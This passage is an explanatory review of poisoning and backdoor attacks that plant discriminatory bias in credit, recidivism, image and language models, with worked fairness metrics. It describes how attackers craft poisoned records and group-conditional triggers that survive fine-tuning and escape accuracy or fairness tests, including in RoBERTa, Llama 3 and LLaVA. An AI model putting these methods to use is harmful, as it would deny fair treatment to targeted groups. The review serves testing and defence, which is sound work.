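# Discriminatory bias planted in AI models by poisoning and tampering, and how to test for it

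## What planted bias is and how unfair outcomes are measured

Planted bias is bias that someone deliberately introduces into an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that it treats groups of people unequally. For example, if a bank trains a lending model on records of past applicants, an attacker who can add false records can make the model refuse women more often than men in the same financial position. Women are then the target group, the group the attacker wants the model to treat worse. This method is called poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to make a model behave as an attacker wants. Tampering is a broader term for any unauthorised or concealed change to a model or to what it depends on, including its data, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its instructions and any documents it retrieves.

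Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, built such a case in the laboratory from the German credit data, a public file of 1,000 loan applicants. They trained a simple model on 800 of the records, then trained it again with 800 poisoned records added. One poisoning method, taken from *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020), widened the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions by 37 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Chan and Tong's own method widened the gap by 78 points but lowered accuracy by 23.5, a loss that a bank would probably notice. Few real attackers could double the size of a training file, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the expected effect of a real attack.

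### Why the average can hide the harm

A lending model of this simple kind gives a weight to each item in an application, such as income, savings or the length of the loan. It adds up the weighted items and approves the loan if the total passes a threshold. Training searches for the weights that best reproduce the outcomes in the file. If applicants were points on a map, the threshold would be a line with approvals on one side and refusals on the other.

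False records shift that line. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) plots the effect in an example with two features. The line tilts slightly, so more of the disadvantaged group fall on the refusal side and more of the advantaged group on the approval side. Applicants far from the line get the same decision as before.

A handful of added records can be enough to change how a model treats a group. *POTs* (2018), a study of how outsiders can push back against an algorithm, describes a simulated loan system, again using the German credit data. Adding ten applications (1.25% of the training set) cut the number of wrongful refusals in one group by nine, but wrongful approvals rose. The training process doesn't favour records that help a group over records that harm it.

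Overall accuracy moves little because it is an average over everybody. If the target group makes up a tenth of applicants and the model's accuracy for that group drops by 20 points, overall accuracy drops by two points. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, separate target damage, the harm to the chosen group, from collateral damage, the harm to everyone else. Their attacker wants to do a lot of target damage without causing any collateral damage. By adding 126 images, they raised the error rate to 74% in one subgroup of a standard photograph collection, while accuracy outside the subgroup stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model. In a collection of faces, 29 images raised the error in one subgroup by 50%.

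Cruder attacks are easier to detect. Poisoning that degrades a model for all inputs usually shows up in accuracy and other standard metrics, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Attacks on fairness can be noticeable too. Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) report in *BadFair* that earlier ones often reduced accuracy by more than 10%, though they were presenting a rival method and so had some reason to stress this.

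### Planted bias and ordinary bias

Most unfairness in AI models is ordinary bias, which a model picks up from its data or design rather than from an attacker. NIST (2022) sorts AI bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds. Systemic bias comes from the way institutions work, statistical bias from samples that do not represent the population, and human bias from habits of thought, often unconscious ones. None of these requires intent to discriminate. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) cites a well-known example, Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph were systematically more accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

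Planted bias differs from ordinary bias in its cause, which can't be determined from outcome figures alone. Annotators who repeatedly mislabel pictures of people with a certain skin colour, an example from Solans and colleagues, can do the same kind of damage to a training set as a saboteur. When Solans and colleagues tested their attack on artificial data, it harmed fairness more where the two groups were already far apart, so a model with a large ordinary gap between groups may be an easier target.

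A deliberate change to training data is not necessarily an attack. The extra loan applications in *POTs*, for example, were added to reduce wrongful refusals. Attackers can also intend harm without planting bias. *Everyone's a little bit racist* describes attackers who exploit the demographic bias already present in a finished model, with no access to its training data or weights, so a search for altered records or weights would correctly find nothing.

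Attackers may plant bias for different reasons. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that some might profit from skewed credit decisions, while others might want to make a government agency's model look unfair in order to discredit it. Xue and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes a toxic-comment filter pass abuse directed at one religious group, and suggest the aim could be to sway public opinion.

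### Where the attacker stands

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can change and what they want. The four main kinds of attacker who might plant bias are outside data contributors, insiders, suppliers of ready-made models, and the deploying organisations themselves.

An outside contributor has the least control. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add records to a pool that the developer later collects, and who cannot see the rest of the training data or the finished model. This attacker can still gather similar data and practise on their own model. They can add records through public comment collections, online surveys and web pages. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case in which extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels labelled "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search.

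A hostile contributor has more influence in federated learning, where several parties train one model together and each sends changes to the model itself to a central server. According to *Fairis* (2026), one published attack of this type adds group bias while keeping overall accuracy steady, and another raised the disparity between groups by 90% at its strongest setting.

Insiders can reach further into the process. Depending on the job, an employee may control labels, weights or the training program's source code, all of which NIST's 2025 catalogue lists as things an attacker might control. An insider may also be able to plant bias without falsifying anything. In an example from Solans and colleagues, the developer of a tool for predicting reoffending could bias it against a group simply by choosing which records to sample.

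The supplier of a ready-made model controls everything about it until delivery. In *Anchoring Bias*, Luo and Shu (2026) consider a provider who chooses the data and architecture, trains the model and uploads it to a public repository. Customers then adapt it with private data that the provider never sees. The provider can still make a fair guess at how they will use it. Anyone who releases a medical model, for example, can expect hospitals to adapt it to their clinical specialties. Firms that hand their data to a contractor for training face a similar risk. They can check the returned model on data they held back, as Cinà and colleagues point out, but a check on overall accuracy can miss damage confined to one group.

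The last party is the organisation that deploys the model. It may want the model to discriminate and want to hide this, and it controls the data, the model, the instructions and much of the evidence that an outside tester sees. Solans and colleagues observe that most fairness methods assume a well-meaning developer. That assumption fails if the organisation wants the discrimination.

### The measures, with a worked example

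Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 50 people in each group are qualified, meaning they would repay. The model decides as follows.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants approved | 45 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 15 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Share approved | 60% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 18% |
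| Accuracy | 80% | 77% |

The statistical parity difference is the difference between two groups in the share who receive the favourable outcome. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and S for the group:

SPD = |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)|

Here it is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. This measure ignores who is qualified.

The equalized odds difference takes qualification into account. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it approves. With Y for the true status (1 for qualified, 0 for unqualified), the measure is the larger of the two differences between the groups:

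EOD = max over y ∈ {0, 1} of |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0)|

The true positive rates differ by 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 and the false positive rates by 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12, so the equalized odds difference is 0.18. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Chan and Tong show that both reach 1 when a model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

Statistical parity difference and equalized odds difference can disagree. If a lender approved 45 people in each group, but in one group all 45 were qualified and in the other only 25 were, the statistical parity difference would be zero and the equalized odds difference would be 0.40. Conversely, in Chan and Tong's version of the German data, about 36% of one sex and 27% of the other have the positive label, so a model that got every case right would show a statistical parity difference of about 0.10 and an equalized odds difference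 of zero. A tester who reports only one measure has in effect chosen a definition of fairness, and should say which one.

Published figures also need careful reading, because papers use the same names and abbreviations for different measures. Mehrabi and colleagues use "EOD" for the difference in true positive rates alone. That gives the same 0.18 in this example but would miss an attack that worked through false positives. Solans and colleagues average the two differences, which gives 0.15. They also use a ratio of approval rates, here 45/60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for hiring, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Courts also look at statistical significance, according to NIST's 2022 report, though they do not apply one uniform test. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a 15-point gap in approvals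 a few times in a hundred.

Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is 77% in the example. Accuracy differs by only three points between the groups, far less than approvals do, because the model makes different kinds of mistake in each. It wrongly refuses 5 people and wrongly approves 15 in the first group, and wrongly refuses 14 and wrongly approves 9 in the second. The total errors are similar, at 20 and 23, but the model refuses loans to nearly three times as many creditworthy people in the second group.

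### Measures for hidden behaviour

Some planted bias takes the form of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, pattern or topic, called the trigger. One measurement of accuracy is not enough to detect this kind of bias, so Luo and Shu use two. The clean gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups on ordinary inputs, and the triggered gap is the same difference on inputs that contain the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

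In the loan example, the clean gap is three points. Suppose all 200 applications now carry a trigger. Decisions in the first group stay the same, but in the second group the model refuses 95 of the 100 applicants and approves five, all of them qualified. Accuracy for the second group falls to 55%, since refusing an unqualified applicant still counts as correct, and the triggered gap is 25 points. If the attacker wanted refusals, the attack success rate in the target group is 95%. That rate overstates the trigger's effect a little, because the model refused 55 of these applicants even without it.

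In real experiments, too, the clean gap can be small while the triggered gap is large. In one of Luo and Shu's tests, on images of skin lesions with women as the target group, the clean gap was below 1.5 points after two rounds of further training, while the triggered gap was still above 27. But a high attack success rate does not by itself indicate discrimination. Xue and colleagues found that in one comment-filtering test, an ordinary backdoor left less than 0.2% difference in accuracy between groups because it affected everyone alike.

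Testers often measure bias in language models with BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), a set of questions about short texts that mention people from different social groups. When the text does not give enough information to answer, the correct reply is that the answer cannot be determined. Choosing a social group is an error, which raises the bias score if the choice fits a stereotype and lowers it if the choice goes against one.

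Testers use these measures in both security tests and fairness tests. A security test checks for ways an attacker could change, or has already changed, a system's behaviour. A fairness test compares a system's outcomes across groups such as races or sexes, and when it uses only ordinary inputs, it can measure only the clean gap.

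## Poisoned records that turn a decision model against a group

Training a model means choosing weights that fit the records as a whole, because no set of weights reproduces every outcome in the file. Ten similar records have about ten times as much influence on those weights as one.

Suppose a lender's training data includes a woman with a modest income and small savings who repaid her loan. An attacker adds ten records of women with nearly the same finances and labels them all as defaults. Approving such applicants would now get ten records wrong, while refusing them would get only one wrong. Training therefore moves the model's threshold so that it refuses women with similar finances who apply later. Men with the same finances may still be approved, because the model can use sex, or details correlated with it, to separate the false records from the men's genuine ones.

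An attacker who can relabel existing records has more effect per record than one who can only add new ones, because each change removes a true example as well as adding a false one.

### From lowering accuracy to widening a gap

Most earlier work on poisoning dealt with attackers who wanted a model to make more mistakes in general, or to misjudge one particular input. In 2020 Solans and colleagues instead devised a method to find records that push the model towards favourable decisions for one group and unfavourable decisions for the other, whatever the individuals' true outcomes. They tried it on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders from Broward County, Florida, released by the news organisation ProPublica and used by researchers to study predictions of reoffending. For comparison, they also added poison designed only to lower accuracy, which widened the gap between groups far less than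 their method did.

They also varied what the attacker knew. In one version the attacker had full access to the model and its training data, while in the other the attacker had only similar data and practised on a substitute model. Both attacks widened the gap, but the second became erratic once the poison passed about 20%, and sometimes reduced accuracy so much that an operator could easily notice. Poison built against logistic regression, a weighted-sum model like the lender's, also worked well against naive Bayes classifiers and support vector machines (another way of drawing a boundary). It had less effect on decision trees and random forests, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions.

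On COMPAS, the attacks raised the rate of wrongly unfavourable predictions for the disadvantaged group and the rate of wrongly favourable ones for the advantaged group. On artificial data, wrongly unfavourable predictions for the disadvantaged group fell, but the gap between the groups still grew because wrongly favourable predictions for the advantaged group rose by more. A tester who counted only wrongly unfavourable predictions for the disadvantaged group would have recorded an improvement on the artificial data.

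Mehrabi and colleagues then made the balance between the two kinds of harm adjustable. In what they call an influence attack, the attacker searches for records that maximise

L = ℓ_acc + λ · ℓ_fair, where ℓ_fair = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · d(xᵢ)

The first term is the model's ordinary error. In the second, zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the advantaged group and 0 otherwise, z̄ is the average of those values, and d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the favourable side. The second term is zero if both groups have the same average distance. For example, if two advantaged people are at +2 and +1 and two disadvantaged people are at 0 and −1, the term is (0.5×2 + 0.5×1 − 0.5×0 + 0.5×1)/4 = 0.5. It grows as the groups move apart, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives this separation. At low values of λ, the attack behaved much like one aimed at accuracy, and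 at higher values it did more damage to fairness. The difference was clearer when the poisoned data was as large as the clean data than when it was a tenth of the size.

Their second method, the anchoring attack, needs no such search. The attacker picks a real person and adds similar false records from the same group but with the opposite label, as in the example of the woman borrower. Mehrabi and colleagues tested both methods on German credit data, COMPAS and a survey of drug use, with gender as the group. The influence attack harmed fairness most. They describe anchoring as subtler and suited to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. They assumed that the defender already filters out unusual records, and kept their poisoned records within what the filter would accept.

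### Aiming at a narrower group

Jagielski and colleagues targeted much smaller groups. Their simplest attack copies the features of people in one subgroup and gives the copies the wrong label. They measured the amount of poison relative to the subgroup's size, so an attacker who targets 50 people with two poisoned records per person adds 100 records, however large the full dataset is.

They defined subgroups by education, race and gender in Adult, a census dataset of about 48,800 people used to train models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. At a poisoning rate of two, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In a model that guessed gender from face photographs, accuracy for one subgroup of Latino and Middle Eastern people fell from 100% to 60%, while accuracy for white people aged 30 to 45 dropped by 15.2%. The face model received only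 pixels, with no field for race or age. Removing group membership from a model's inputs therefore doesn't protect the group if the model can infer membership from the other inputs.

Subgroups that a clustering program found in the data were usually easier to damage than subgroups defined by demographic labels. On Adult, 48 false records cut accuracy in one cluster by 66.7 points, while the worst result for a demographic subgroup at the same rate was 25 points. An attacker with a particular group in mind can't simply pick the easiest target. But a cluster may overlap heavily with a race or age group without matching any category on a tester's list, so the tester could miss the damage. More poison did not always do more harm. For the worst-hit demographic subgroup on Adult, the loss was 46.7 points at a rate of one and 25 at a rate of two.

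*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirmed that vulnerability varies widely between subgroups of the Adult dataset, even under stronger attacks that can alter features as well as labels. Results from testing one or two groups are therefore weak evidence about the rest.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on automatic defences. If a model in effect takes a separate vote among the training records of each subgroup, an attacker can control the result for a subgroup by adding enough records to outvote its genuine members. In a file of *n* records drawn from *k* subgroups, an attack of at most *n/k* records is enough to change such a model's output more often than not. With 10,000 records and 50 subgroups, that is 200 records. Real models fit this description only partly, and even at a poisoning rate of two, no subgroup in the experiments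 fell to zero accuracy. People can still detect the attack with a varied, carefully labelled validation set if they know which subgroups to include.

### Why matching labels to groups works

In November 2025 Chan and Tong took the idea to its extreme. They asked what happens if every false record has a label that matches its group, positive for one group and negative for the other. They proved their answer for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each item in an application as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the pieces together. For a person in group S with features X₁, X₂ and so on, the odds of a positive label are

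odds = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(S | Y=1) / P(S | Y=0)] × [P(X₁ | Y=1) / P(X₁ | Y=0)] × …

and the model gives a favourable decision when the odds exceed 1.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 records, 500 from each of two groups, with 300 positives in group A and 200 in group B. Group A supplies 300 of the 500 positive records (60%) and 200 of the 500 negative ones (40%), so membership of A multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. If an attacker adds 100 positive A records and 100 negative B records, group A supplies 400 of 600 positives (66.7%) and 200 of 600 negatives (33.3%), and the multiplier rises to 2.0. The multiplier for group B falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

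With *k* added records of each kind, the ratio for A is (300 + *k*)/200, which has no upper limit. It reaches 4 at 500 of each, when there are as many poisoned records as clean ones. An insider who can change labels needs fewer false records. Relabelling 50 negative A records as positive and 50 positive B records as negative gives a ratio of 0.70/0.30, or 2.3. That takes 100 false records, half the 200 that produced a ratio of 2.0.

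The false records also weaken the effect of the model's other inputs. Suppose its one other input is whether an applicant has a high income, which is true of 300 of the 500 positive records and 150 of the 500 negative ones. High income then doubles the odds, and low income multiplies them by 0.57. If half of the false records with each label have high incomes, income is unrelated to outcome in the added batch, and the two factors move towards 1, to 1.75 and 0.63. The numbers of positive and negative records stay equal, so the first factor in the formula remains 1.

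| Applicant | Odds before | Decision before | Odds after | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high income | 3.00 | Approve | 3.50 | Approve |
| Group A, low income | 0.86 | Refuse | 1.25 | Approve |
| Group B, high income | 1.33 | Approve | 0.88 | Refuse |
| Group B, low income | 0.38 | Refuse | 0.31 | Refuse |

The clean model decides by income alone. After 200 records are added, it decides by group alone, and the statistical parity difference is 1. Yet accuracy on the original 1,000 records falls only from 65% to 60%, because income was weak evidence. A lender with better information would lose more accuracy, and an attacker would need more records to outweigh that information.

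Chan and Tong prove that as the number of such records grows, the group factor increases without bound, the other factors approach 1, and the classifier eventually decides by group alone. The proof assumes an attacker with an unlimited budget and a naive Bayes model that receives the group as an input. In their actual attack, they reused the features of real people instead of random ones, which usually widened the gap further for the same number of records. Most features of a false record then also look ordinary, and only the combination of group and label is suspicious.

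### How stealthy is it?

Chan and Tong tested the attack on the German credit, drug use and COMPAS datasets, with gender as the group. They used four types of model: naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees, and k-nearest neighbours, which copies the outcomes of the most similar people in the training data. The table covers the tests in which they added as many poisoned records as there were clean ones (800 for German credit, 1,500 for drug use and 5,771 for COMPAS). Each cell shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, then the change in equalized odds difference.

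| Model | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.0, +0.45 | −40.5, +0.83 | −41.9, +0.78 |
| Logistic regression | −23.5, +0.83 | −24.4, +0.83 | −28.1, +0.77 |
| Decision tree | −21.5, +0.77 | −20.5, +0.73 | −30.6, +0.78 |
| K-nearest neighbours | −18.5, +0.32 | −24.9, +0.75 | −4.4, +0.16 |

In four of the twelve settings, the equalized odds difference reached 1, the most unfair score possible on this measure. No rival method produced a score of 1 in any setting.

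It is much weaker as a demonstration of stealth. Eleven of the twelve models lost at least 18.5 percentage points of accuracy, although Chan and Tong describe the impact on accuracy as minimal and argue that the attack can go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the group concerned. Naive Bayes on German credit lost 41 points, so its accuracy was then at most 59%, whereas giving every applicant in that file the negative label would be right 70% of the time.

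This loss of accuracy is hard to avoid when an attacker aims for maximum unfairness. Based on the share of positive labels in each group, a rule that used only gender would be right about 62% of the time on German credit, 59% on drug use and 51% on COMPAS. The more accurate the clean model, the more accuracy it loses if poisoning reduces it to that rule.

A poisoning attack that makes a model only partly unfair can reduce its accuracy much less. Chan and Tong's best evidence for this comes from the older anchoring attack, which they ran in two versions, one choosing the poisoned set that most harmed fairness and the other the set that best preserved accuracy. Against logistic regression on COMPAS, the accuracy-preserving version raised the equalized odds difference by 0.34 and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, while the version that most harmed fairness raised the difference by 0.67 and lowered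 accuracy by 13.4 points. Chan and Tong's own attack raised the difference by only another 0.11 and lowered accuracy by a further 14.7 points. Its main advantage is on decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, where anchoring often had little effect and in several cases narrowed the gap.

At most of the smaller budgets, for which they give plots but no table, their attack produced more unfairness than anchoring did, and in many settings accuracy was similar. With naive Bayes and logistic regression, though, the extra unfairness came with extra errors. The attack is therefore competitive with earlier ones at smaller budgets, but the results don't establish that a small fraction of false records can produce gaps anything like those in the table while accuracy holds steady. The attacker in these tests also had the unusual advantages of access to the clean training file and the chance to generate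 100 candidate sets of poison and keep the best.

### Does training for fairness protect a model?

Chan and Tong attacked ordinary models with no fairness measures in place. Developers who worry about discrimination often add a constraint to training, looking for the weights that minimise error while keeping the gap between groups on the training data below a limit δ. They could reasonably expect a model trained this way to resist planted bias.

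Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that a model trained with a fairness constraint can be more vulnerable to poisoning than one trained without it. They trained logistic regression on 2,111 COMPAS records and measured the gap between racial groups as the equalized odds difference. In their more restrictive test, the attacker could only choose genuine records to add, up to a tenth of the number in the clean training data. The attacker chose the added records separately for each type of model, and the table shows results on clean test data.

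| Limit on the gap in training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Gap, clean | Gap, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 87.6% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 87.4% | 71.6% | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The constrained models were fairer than the unconstrained model when trained on clean data, but both less accurate and less fair when trained on poisoned data. Of the models trained on poisoned data, the one with the strictest limit had the widest gap.

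This happens because a fairness constraint gives more weight to small groups. Black defendants with the positive label made up 7.2% of the clean training records, or about 150 people. An attacker who can add a tenth as many records as the file already holds can add 211, enough to outnumber them, and Chang and colleagues found that their most effective poison went mostly into this group. An unconstrained model can misclassify the poisoned records with little effect on its overall accuracy, because they are few, and in the experiments it got nearly all of them wrong. A model that must equalise error rates has to fit the poisoned records better, make more mistakes elsewhere, or both. When the difference in error rates was limited to 0.01, the model got about 20% of the poisoned records right, and much of the lost accuracy fell on white defendants, the majority. So the group that suffers most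 from poisoning may depend on whether the developer trained for fairness.

The attacker in this study, however, wanted to reduce accuracy and used the fairness constraint to do it. Chang and colleagues had also removed the 40% of COMPAS records that were hardest to classify. A model reaches only about 67% accuracy on the full file, so the falls from 94% were measured on an unusually easy version of the task.

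Their results also contain some evidence that the constraint can protect a model, though less as it tightens. When they let the attacker change labels but designed the poison without regard to fairness, the COMPAS gap was 0.28 for the unconstrained model and 0.13, 0.19 and 0.25 for the constrained ones, from the loosest limit to the strictest. On Adult, the same kind of poison produced larger gaps with the constraint, at 0.07, 0.21 and 0.27, than the 0.06 without it. Even randomly flipped labels raised the gap on Adult to 0.24 under the two stricter limits, while on COMPAS they left it at 0.10 or below.

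Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, compared two definitions of fairness and let the attacker target accuracy, fairness or a mixture. They used support vector machines and the same reduced version of COMPAS, again with poison equal to a tenth of the clean file. When the attacker targeted only fairness, tightening the equalized odds limit from 0.12 to 0.05 widened the gap on test data, from 0.126 to 0.185 when the attacker chose among genuine records and from 0.120 to 0.184 when some labels could be false. When the attacker targeted only accuracy, tightening the limit narrowed the gap. Van and colleagues report that stricter limits also narrowed the gap for a third attack, which alters features, but their figures show a clear fall at only one of the five mixtures they tried.

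The results for statistical parity were more favourable. When the attacker chose among genuine records and targeted only fairness, the gap fell from 0.195 to 0.099 as the limit tightened, close to the 0.095 that the strictest model showed without any poison. This is probably because misleading labels distort the quantity that an equalized odds constraint is meant to control, while statistical parity ignores labels. However, tightening the limit to 0.05 cut accuracy from 88.7% to 76.8% even on clean data. Van and colleagues did not compare against an unconstrained model, so their results show the effect of a stricter constraint but not whether having none would have been better.

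Further tests used smaller amounts of poison, with an equalized odds limit of 0.07 and an attack aimed mainly at accuracy. Adding genuine records equal to 2.5% of the clean file, about 53 records, lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 88.2% but left the gap at 0.086, the same as without poison. The gap reached 0.134 only at 15%, when accuracy had fallen to 79.9%. A routine accuracy check would have detected this attack at a much smaller amount of poison than a fairness test.

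Whether fairness training makes a model safer or more vulnerable depends on the definition of fairness, the strictness of the limit, the size of the smallest group and whether the attacker planned for the constraint, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the model with a limit of 0.01 met it on the poisoned training file but showed a gap of 0.37 on clean test data. A developer's fairness figure from the training file is therefore no evidence that the model is free of planted bias, and a tester needs records that the attacker had no chance to alter.

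## Hidden triggers that switch discrimination on

Testing a model on records that an attacker never touched can miss planted bias that depends on a trigger, because ordinary inputs show only how differently the model treats groups when the trigger is absent.

### Why an ordinary backdoor treats everyone alike

To plant an ordinary backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some training records and gives them all the same label, whether or not it is correct. The simplest rule that fits these records is to assign that label whenever the trigger is present. This rule doesn't depend on anything else in the input, including any sign of a person's group, so the model makes the same mistake for everyone.

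In October 2024, Xue and colleagues found that altering only the target group's records is not enough to make a backdoor discriminate. They used Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless. Comments on Jewish topics were the target group, and "harmless" was the answer the attacker wanted. When only target-group comments carried the trigger in training, the model called 97.6% of triggered target-group comments harmless, but also 97.4% of other triggered comments. The triggered gap was 1.5 points. The training data contained no triggered comments about other groups, so nothing in it contradicted the simple rule that any comment with the trigger is harmless.

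The backdoor became specific to the target group when the training data also included comments about other groups that contained the trigger but had correct labels. The trigger alone no longer predicted the label, so the model had to combine it with signs of the group. The attack success rate outside the target group fell to 24.4%, and the gap with the trigger present rose to 25.6 points. A trigger tuned for this purpose raised the gap to 45.5 points. Some of the poisoned records in such an attack are therefore correctly labelled, and a search for wrong labels would miss them.

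Xue and colleagues express the attacker's aims as three quantities to maximise. In these, f̂ is the poisoned model, x ⊕ τ is an input x with the trigger τ added, y is the correct answer, and yᵗ is the answer the attacker wants. D is the set of all inputs, Gₜ is the set of the target group's inputs, and Gₙₜ is the set of everyone else's. 𝟙[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

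- Accuracy on clean inputs: (1/|D|) Σ 𝟙[f̂(x) = y], summed over D
- Failure on triggered inputs from the target group: (1/|Gₜ|) Σ 𝟙[f̂(x ⊕ τ) = yᵗ], summed over Gₜ
- Correct answers on triggered inputs from everyone else: (1/|Gₙₜ|) Σ 𝟙[f̂(x ⊕ τ) = y], summed over Gₙₜ

The first aim concerns average accuracy, so a model could meet it and still have a wide gap between groups on clean inputs. Luo and Shu rule this out by also requiring the gap to be close to zero on clean inputs and large on triggered ones.

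Group membership here depends on what the input contains. In the Jigsaw test it is the subject of the comment, whoever wrote it.

### Results on text and images

Xue and colleagues compared their attack with an ordinary backdoor and with the label-flipping attack of Jagielski and colleagues, which uses no trigger. They tested all three on the same data, using RoBERTa, a language model often adapted for classifying text, and poisoned 15% of the training set.

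| | Accuracy, clean inputs | Clean gap (points) | Triggered gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.3% | 2.67 | – |
| Label flipping | 71.2% | 75.8 | – |
| Ordinary backdoor | 88.7% | 3.87 | 0.42 |
| Group-conditional backdoor | 88.4% | 3.15 | 45.5 |

Any fairness test would expose the label flipping. On clean comments, the group-conditional backdoor left a smaller gap than the ordinary backdoor did, and other fairness measures changed only a little. The statistical parity difference rose from 14.3 to 18.5 points, and the difference in true positive rates rose from 7.4 to 8.2. A tester with an unpoisoned copy of the model might notice the rise in the statistical parity difference, but few testers have such a copy.

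With the trigger present, the model called 91.1% of target-group comments harmless, compared with 21.8% of the others, a gap of 69 points. As in the loan example, this gap understates the harm, because some of the answers the attacker wants are also correct. A tester would have to look at toxic comments alone to find out how much abuse gets through.

The attack also worked on Llama 3, a larger language model, though Xue and colleagues trained only its final classifying layer. Its triggered gap on Jigsaw was 42.8 points. When three models classified short messages as positive or negative, with women as the target group, the gaps ranged from 49 to 56 points. The widest gaps, 77 to 79 points, came from a test in which the attack made models classify news about Asia as sport. The news test shows that the mechanism works, but it is a weak proxy for discrimination against people.

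*TrojFair* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in image classifiers trained on faces and on photographs of skin conditions. The face classifiers estimated age, and the target group was women. The ordinary backdoor produced a triggered gap of 0.95 points and the group-conditional one a gap of 49.6, while accuracy on clean images fell from 71.7% to 71.6%. In one of the skin collections, the target group was patients with dark skin, and the attacker wanted the model to answer "malignant". With the trigger present, one model gave that answer for 94% of the target group's images and 12% of other patients', and the triggered gap was 57.6 points.

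In the second skin collection, where the target group was patients under 20, the triggered gap reached 65.7 points. The clean gap was 13.1 points without the attack and 13.7 with it. A backdoored model therefore need not have a small clean gap. The attacker only needs to keep that gap close to its original size, so a tester could correctly trace the 13.7-point gap to unrepresentative data and still miss the backdoor.

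An earlier backdoor attack on fairness targeted federated learning. *Unfair Trojan* (Furth, Khreishah and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2022) describes how it raised the difference in favourable outcomes between groups by up to 30% without a significant loss of accuracy. According to Zheng and colleagues, this attack requires the ability to replace the shared model, whereas theirs only requires altering training data.

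### Surviving further training

When customers train a downloaded model further, they tend to overwrite any ordinary backdoor in it. Luo and Shu tested whether planted discrimination would fade in the same way. They used models that take an image and a written question, and their main results come from LLaVA, an open model with seven billion parameters. The models classified photographs of skin lesions. The attack targeted women, and the attacker's chosen answer was "melanoma". The two later rounds of training used lesions from other parts of the body, and they repeated these rounds with three different training methods.

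Luo and Shu's attack began with a gap of 49.2 points on triggered images, and 27.6 to 33.0 points remained after both rounds, depending on the method. Under one method, the model was then right on 62% of triggered images of women and 93% of triggered images of men. Without the trigger, the gap was between 0.6 and 1.5 points and accuracy was above 95%. Luo and Shu also adapted two older attacks to this kind of model. The gap fell from 64.3 points to between 8.8 and 10.1 for the image version, and from 55.7 to between 5.9 and 7.3 for the text version. Luo and Shu's own attack differs from these in that the attacker prepared the trigger in advance to withstand later updates.

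The model looked worse on delivery, before any further training, when its clean gap was 8.4 points and its clean accuracy was 79%. The gap may come more from the early stage of training than from the backdoor, because the older attacks had similar clean gaps at that point and Luo and Shu give no figures for an unpoisoned model. A customer who tested the model only after adapting it would have seen the most reassuring figures.

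Other settings gave weaker results. On chest X-rays, with men as the target group, a triggered gap of 13.7 to 15.3 points remained, and the model was right on only 56% of clean images. On the skin images, two smaller models kept or widened their triggered gaps, one of them to about 70 points. But their clean gaps after the updates were roughly 6 to 11 points, enough to attract attention. When Luo and Shu tested the backdoor on patients from a different population, LLaVA's triggered gap was only 5 to 7 points.

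It is also unclear whether Luo and Shu's two later training rounds used clean data. They write that they poisoned a tenth of the training data "at each stage", and their stages include those rounds. But in their scenario, the customer carries out the later rounds on private data that the attacker can't reach. If the later data did contain poison, the experiment partly renewed the bias, and the figures overstate how well it survives clean training. The same uncertainty applies to their finding that two standard defences weakened the backdoor without removing it.

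### Who could place the trigger

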